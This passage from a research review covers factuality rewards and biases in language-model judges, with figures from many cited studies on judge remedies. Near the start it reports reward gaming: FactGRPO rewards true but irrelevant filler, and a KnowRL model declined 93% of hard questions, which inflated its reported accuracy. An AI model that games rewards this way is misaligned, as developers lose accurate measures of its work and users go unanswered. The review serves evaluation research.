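A developer could try to avoid these problems by rewarding factual accuracy directly. But a reward for true claims creates a different shortcut, because an answer can be full of true statements that the user didn't ask for. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found this weakness in a method called FactGRPO. A program extracts the claims from an answer and looks for evidence to support each one. If T is the total number of claims and S the number with support, the main part of the reward is

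S / (1 + T).

An answer with eight supported claims out of ten earns 8/11, or 0.73. If the model adds ten true but irrelevant claims, the reward rises to 18/21, or 0.86. Another part of the reward covers relevance, but it contributed only about 0.03 of an average total near 0.3. Amatya and colleagues scored biographies written by the trained model and found that those with more of this filler earned higher rewards.

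That shows that filler raises the reward, but not that training increased the amount of filler. Filler appeared in 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that gave long answers. The reward also barely changed during training, which lasted about a tenth as long as in the original work. With longer training, the model might have learned to add more filler.

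Amatya and colleagues compared five factuality methods on the same 8-billion-parameter model. None substantially improved on the untrained model, and some of the apparent gains came from answering less. One method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model is right with probability p, an attempt scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds.

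The version of KnowRL released by its developers declined 93% of 500 hard questions, compared with 10% for the model it started from. It answered only two questions correctly, down from nine, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure excluded declined questions. Training doesn't always have this result. When Amatya and colleagues ran the full method themselves, their model almost never declined a training question.

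Another method, FAITH, had the highest share of supported claims in biographies, but its biographies averaged three words. The reward was probably not the main cause of their short length, because the answers had already shrunk from 274 words to three in an earlier stage, when the model learned to imitate short reference answers.

Amatya and colleagues suggest exploring rewards that count only claims that are both supported and relevant. Such rewards would also need a reliable relevance check. When the researchers compared a language model's relevance judgments with human labels, the model was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. A reward based on that filter would often penalise a model for including relevant claims.

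## What makes a judge give more weight to correctness?

Asking a judge about accuracy alone clearly makes it give more weight to correctness, and so does giving it trustworthy facts to compare with the answer. Warnings about style help some judges a great deal, but the usual tests can't show whether a warned judge ignores style or has begun to count it against an answer. Adding judges does little, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

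### One question at a time

Wu and Aji responded to the mixed verdicts they had found by splitting the question. They asked GPT-4, crowd raters and expert raters which answer was more accurate, which was more helpful and which was better written, and calculated separate Elo ratings for each. GPT-4 received each question in its own prompt. For comparison, it also answered all three in a single prompt. These are its ratings of four kinds of long answer:

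| Kind of answer | Overall verdict | Accuracy, separate prompt | Accuracy, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1482 | 1200 | 1284 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1206 | 993 | 1054 |
| About three major factual errors | 861 | 794 | 805 |
| Correct, in broken English | 771 | 1018 | 911 |

GPT-4's overall verdicts implied that an answer with major factual errors would beat a correct one in broken English 63% of the time. When GPT-4 was asked only about accuracy, that figure fell to 22%, the same as in the expert raters' overall verdicts. GPT-4 had no more information than before, so the new question must have changed how much weight it gave to errors or how carefully it looked for them. Weight was at least part of the problem, because in some of its overall verdicts GPT-4 had preferred an answer with major errors to a shorter correct one even though it had detected errors.

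Language still affected the accuracy ratings. If two answers are both correct, neither should win on accuracy, but the ratings imply that the grammatical one would win 74% of the time, far below the 98% implied by the overall verdicts. Some of the remaining preference for grammatical answers may be reasonable, because broken English can hide what an answer claims. The expert raters' accuracy ratings imply 65% for the same comparison.

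The single prompt worked less well. It raised the false answer's chance of beating the ungrammatical one to 35%, and the grammatical correct answer's chance to 90%. Wu and Aji suspect that the three questions influenced one another.

Crowd raters did not improve when asked only about accuracy. They rated the answers with major errors at 1030, slightly above the ungrammatical ones (1015) and only slightly below the correct ones (1056). Even when the question is clear, a rater who has not checked the facts has little basis for judging accuracy.

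A developer who needs a single winner still has to combine the separate ratings, but can choose how to weight them. GPT-4 rated the false answers higher than the ungrammatical ones for both language (995 against 560) and helpfulness (926 against 908). When all three ratings are averaged equally, the false answers win again, with 905 against 829, so equal weighting is a poor choice when the facts matter. If helpfulness and language count equally, accuracy needs just over half of the total weight to put the ungrammatical answers ahead.

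### Supplying the facts

Asking a judge to consider accuracy doesn't help if the judge can't tell which answer is accurate. Providing a reference answer can help, as it did when Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade mathematics. But a list of reference answers is rarely complete, and a judge may reject a correct answer that isn't on it.

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), a language model judge with a list of references graded 624 answers to short factual questions. It accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 right ones, mostly where the list was incomplete. Chae and colleagues' judge of Korean fire-safety answers also rejected right answers more often than it accepted wrong ones.

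Feng and colleagues then built a grader, FactForm, that looks for evidence when the references don't settle the matter. A language model sees only the question, writes up to three Wikipedia searches, and condenses the results into a short factual note. Because it never sees the answer at this stage, a persuasive wrong answer can't steer the search. The judge then fills in a form with fixed choices, and a program works out the score:

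- An answer that matches a reference gets 1.
- Otherwise the note decides, with 1 if it supports the answer and 0 if it contradicts it.
- If the note is silent and the answer differs from the references, the judge uses its own knowledge, but an answer it believes correct gets only 0.75.
- A false statement about the very thing asked cuts the score to a quarter.

On this form, the judge's general impression of whether a careful fact-checker would accept the answer makes up only 10% of the final score, so a reaction to style can have little effect on the score.

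Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on 998 new answers, 400 of which people had labeled after looking up the facts themselves. The best of the eight graders they compared it with was a judge that saw only the references and gave yes-or-no verdicts:

| Grader | Average score for wrong answers | Average shortfall from 1 for right answers | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| References only | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
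| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

Retrieved facts greatly reduced the judge's error on right answers but made it more lenient toward wrong ones. Which judge has the lower average error depends on the share of answers that are right. If that share is c, FactForm's average error is 0.082c + 0.073(1 − c) and the other judge's is 0.198c + 0.027(1 − c), so FactForm does better when c is above about 28%. The stricter judge may be the better choice for a model that is usually wrong, or for a task where accepting a false answer would do serious harm.

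Retrieved text can also show that an answer agrees with a source without showing that it is correct. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a policy chatbot's replies to students from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 had access to the retrieved policy text. Its average score for whether replies were grounded in that text was 1.67, close to the human raters' 1.63, but its average for correctness was 1.44, compared with their 1.24. Agreement on individual replies was weak, with a kappa of 0.14 for correctness and 0.40 for groundedness.

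Even when a judge finds the right source, it may misread what the source establishes. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark for invented claims in longer conversations, includes two legal examples. In one, the judge rejected a citation of a genuine court decision because it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers. In the other, it accepted an opinion about the trademark "Fish-Fri" as support for a detailed legal framework, but according to the human judge, the opinion doesn't contain that framework.

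### Sentence by sentence

A long answer may contain one false sentence among many true ones, and a single score for the whole answer can hide it. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained a reward model to judge each sentence separately. The model first checks whether the sentence matches the supporting documents, then reasons about whether it is true. A sentence can seem to match and still be false. For example, a document may give 1949 as the publication date of George Orwell's novel *1984*, and an answer may state that he wrote it in 1949, when he wrote it in 1948.

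The training and test data came from answers to Chinese search queries, split into 93,322 sentences, of which people had marked 13% as wrong. Ma and colleagues scored the models on wrong sentences with the F1 measure,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of flagged sentences that really are wrong, and R is the share of wrong sentences that the model flags. Flagging every sentence in the test set would score about 0.22.

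| Reward model | F1 for wrong sentences | Finds the worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| One verdict per sentence | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| Compares with documents, then reasons | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

Most of the gain in F1 came from judging sentences separately, although the first model was at a disadvantage because Ma and colleagues applied its single score to every sentence. With about four answers per query, guessing would find the worst one about a quarter of the time. Even the best version missed most of the errors it was built to find, or raised many false alarms.

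The sentence-level reward was still useful in training. Ma and colleagues trained a model on 9,423 queries and tested it on 94 separate, difficult ones. GPT-4.1 judged 48 of the model's answers fully correct before training, 53 after training with only a reward for preferred answers, and 59 after training with both rewards.

### Analysis before the verdict

A developer can also make the judge work through both answers before it chooses. Soumik tested this "analysis first" prompt against a minimal one, along with a combined method that adds scores on five criteria, shows each pair in both orders and records a tie if the two verdicts disagree. He used 400 pairs labeled with human preferences and 200 adversarial pairs, in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficially attractive features. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels:

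| Judge | Human preferences: minimal / analysis first / combined | Adversarial pairs: minimal / analysis first / combined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 65.2 / 69.5 | 74.0 / 87.0 / 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 65.5 / 71.0 | 80.0 / 83.0 / 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.0 / 69.5 | 66.5 / 70.5 / 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 65.4 / 65.7 | 73.4 / 76.4 / 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 66.2 / 65.5 | 83.5 / 83.5 / 76.5 |

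The adversarial pairs matter more here, because people's preferences may themselves depend on style. Analyzing the answers first helped Claude a lot on these pairs and didn't lower any judge's score. The smaller gains for the other judges could be due to chance. The combined method lowered three judges' scores, because its ties are always wrong when one answer is clearly better. On natural pairs, its gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Soumik's paper is inconsistent about whether Claude's gain from analyzing first does too.

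A list of criteria alone made little difference. When judges scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before giving a verdict, agreement changed by about two points at most, except on the adversarial pairs, where Llama's score fell by eight.

None of these methods removed the preference for formatting. The analysis-first method reduced Claude's bias score from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60. If a judge never declares a tie, +0.49 means it still picks the Markdown version about 75% of the time when the content is identical. Under the combined method, Claude's bias score rose to +0.73 even though its agreement with people improved the most, so a developer who tracked only agreement would have missed the increase.

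### Warnings and second looks

Yin and colleagues tried two ways of telling a judge about a specific bias. One adds a warning to the prompt before the judge decides. In the other, called self-debiasing, the judge first gives an ordinary verdict, then writes a critique of whether the bias influenced it, and then decides again. These are the percentages of pairs in which the judge picked the correct answer:

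| Judge | Wrong answer has invented citations: ordinary / warned / self-debiased | Wrong answer is well formatted: ordinary / warned / self-debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |

Self-debiasing improved 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, but the warning worked better against invented citations. Claude had wrongly preferred 106 answers with such citations; the warning corrected 62 of these verdicts and self-debiasing corrected 28. Yin and colleagues found that when the critique failed, it had typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, yet concluded that the verdict was unbiased because the answer was still relevant to the question. The judge had found the error but given it too little weight, so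 more facts would not have changed the outcome.

A developer may not know which bias to name. Yin and colleagues found that asking Claude to look for "any systematic bias" worked nearly as well as naming the bias, but this holds only for some biases. When the wrong answer was longer, the general instruction raised accuracy by 0.8 points, while naming the bias raised it by 4.6. With invented citations, the gains were 2.0 and 5.6 points. In both cases, defining all seven biases without saying which one applied made up nearly all of the difference. An external critic, a small model trained to detect four other biases, was less reliable and lowered accuracy in five of nine combinations on the new tests.

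In all these tests, the wrong answer has the citations or the formatting, so a judge could score well by penalizing them without checking whether either answer is correct. Ruling this out would also require pairs in which the correct answer cites real research and the wrong one cites nothing. Telling judges to ignore style doesn't guarantee that they will. Jadhav and colleagues gave their two graders that instruction, and both still deducted points for grammar in essays.

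### Taking style out

A more direct approach is to remove differences in style before the judge sees the answers. Soumik recommends converting all answers to one format but did not test this. Stripping Markdown is easy, and Zhao and colleagues did so before researchers voted on scientific answers, but it leaves confident wording and invented citations in place. A language model can rewrite these, but it may also change the claims, as happened with a few of the research ideas that Ji and colleagues had a model restyle.

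Ji and colleagues instead leave the text unchanged and describe its style to the judge. Their small trained model, SciStyleExtractor, takes a research idea and produces a note for the judge to read with it. The note gives the kind of style, how far it departs from neutral writing, and an instruction such as not to reward elaboration. With the note, the average rate at which four general-purpose judges recognised better substance rose from 0.504 to 0.759, and the rate at which they preferred a plain, sound idea to a weak one presented persuasively rose from 0.554 to 0.899. Llama had done very badly without the note, but the gains are still large when Llama is excluded, from 0.62 to 0.82 and from 0.70 to 0.88.

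On average, the judges became only slightly less sensitive to style, with the style bias index falling from 0.566 to 0.501. The index rose for two of the four judges, from 0.28 to 0.51 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.2, possibly because the note led them to spread their scores more widely. A wider spread would also raise the other two rates, because equal scores count as failures.

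Results for Qwen3.5-4B show how the source of the note matters:

| Source of information about style | Style bias index | Substance recognition | Wins over packaged weak ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| Prompt to consider style | 0.746 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
| Note from a general language model | 1.279 | 0.497 | 1.000 |
| Note from the trained extractor | 0.380 | 0.890 | 0.953 |

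When given notes from a general language model, the judge never preferred a packaged weak idea, but it recognised better substance only half the time and its scores moved twice as much with style. Ji and colleagues call this overcorrection. A judge can therefore get a perfect score on pairs where the weak idea always has the packaging, even if it has become worse at judging ideas. The trained extractor did not have this problem on these ideas, but it may do less well on kinds of packaging it was not trained to recognise.

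Other methods adjust the verdicts afterward. Length control fits a statistical model of how differences in length affect a judge's choices, then predicts each choice as if both answers were equally long. In its simplest form, such a model is

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ × d),

where θ_A and θ_B are the qualities of the two models that wrote the answers, d is the difference in length, and γ is the effect of length on the judge. A developer can add terms for headings, bullets and bold type, and rank the models by θ alone. Suppose A always uses bullets and B never does, and bullets alone would win 57% of comparisons, which makes γ about 0.28. If A wins 60% of the time, its adjusted chance is only about 53%.

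The adjustment assumes that the statistical model can separate style from quality. If better language models also use more bullets, part of their real advantage may end up in γ. A also gets the same correction whether its answers are true or false.

Multicalibration, the method in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), corrects the judge's confidence instead. Suppose that in some group of comparisons the judge reports 80% confidence in the first answer, but people preferred that answer only 60% of the time. Within that group, the method lowers the confidence toward 60%. For a group g and a range of confidence I, the error to be reduced is

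|E[Y − f(X) | X in g, f(X) in I]|,

where f(X) is the judge's confidence in the first answer, and Y is 1 if people preferred it and 0 if not. The method searches for groups with large errors, and a developer can also name some, such as comparisons in which the first answer is longer.

Across five datasets, this method cut error linked to position by a median of 64%, error linked to length by 60%, and error linked to the judge's own model family by 46%. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. On the largest dataset, the remaining length-related error was 5.6%, compared with at least 19% for every other method, including length control.

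But "accuracy" here means agreement with human preferences. If the labelers overlooked errors in polished answers, the corrected judge will learn to overlook them too. The same procedure could use labels for correctness, but someone would have to check thousands of answers. The paper also did not test grammar or formatting as groups.

### Why juries disappoint

If judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote of five judges that are each right 80% of the time would be right 94% of the time. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested how far real judges fall short of this.

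They measured the correlation between the errors of different votes, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the votes are always right or wrong together. When several votes came from one Qwen3 model on the adversarial pairs, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97. For MiniMax models it was 0.66 to 0.71. Their formula for correlated votes lets the chance of a correct vote, q, differ from pair to pair:

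q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), with s = 1/ρ − 1,

where p is the accuracy of a single vote. When ρ is high, q is close to 0 or 1 for most pairs, so every vote goes the same way. With p at 80% and ρ at 0.7, five votes reach a correct majority in only 81% of cases, a gain of less than one percentage point. The formula's predictions were typically within a percentage point of the accuracy that Yang and colleagues observed, while predictions that assumed independence were off by eight or nine.

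The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of the adversarial pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because it was right less than half the time, adding votes would have lowered its accuracy if the votes had been independent, so the correlation between them helped slightly. A single stronger judge, GLM-5.1, was right on 90.0% of these pairs.

Mixing judges from different companies also gave smaller gains than it would have if their errors were independent. Style is a likely source of shared error, since four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred Markdown. Voting can strengthen such a preference. If three judges each choose a polished wrong answer 60% of the time, and their choices are otherwise independent, the majority will choose it 65% of the time.

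Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate. When a weak judge debated a much stronger one, accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. But Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7%, no better than GLM-5.1 alone. The software recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't read a judge's opening verdict, so part of the rise may come from fixing those failures rather than from the debate.

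### Missing knowledge and misplaced weight

Reference answers, retrieved facts and comparison with documents give the judge knowledge it may lack. Warnings, notes about style, length control and multicalibration only change how much weight it gives to what it already notices. Asking a separate question about accuracy, or asking for analysis before the verdict, probably has mostly this second effect, although either could also make a judge look harder for errors. Juries fit neither group well, because they add knowledge only when some judges know what the others don't.

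The earlier formula for a judge that chooses by formatting when it misses an error, m × (1 + b)/2, gives a rough idea of what each kind of remedy can achieve. Suppose the judge misses 40% of errors and has a bias score of +0.76:

| | Bias unchanged | Bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Misses 40% of errors** | 35% | 20% |
| **Misses 20% of errors** | 18% | 10% |

The figures are the share of trials in which the formatted wrong answer wins. Even without any bias, the judge would still guess whenever it missed the error, so on hard questions only better knowledge can bring the rate close to zero. If the judge notices errors but discounts them, as Claude did with invented citations, the formula doesn't apply and the weights need to change.

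A developer can find out which remedy a judge needs by comparing polished and clumsy answers, as in the boiling water example. If the judge often picks the false answer when both are polished, it needs facts. If it errs only when the true answer is clumsy, it needs a different question or a warning, along with a check that it hasn't simply learned to penalize good writing.
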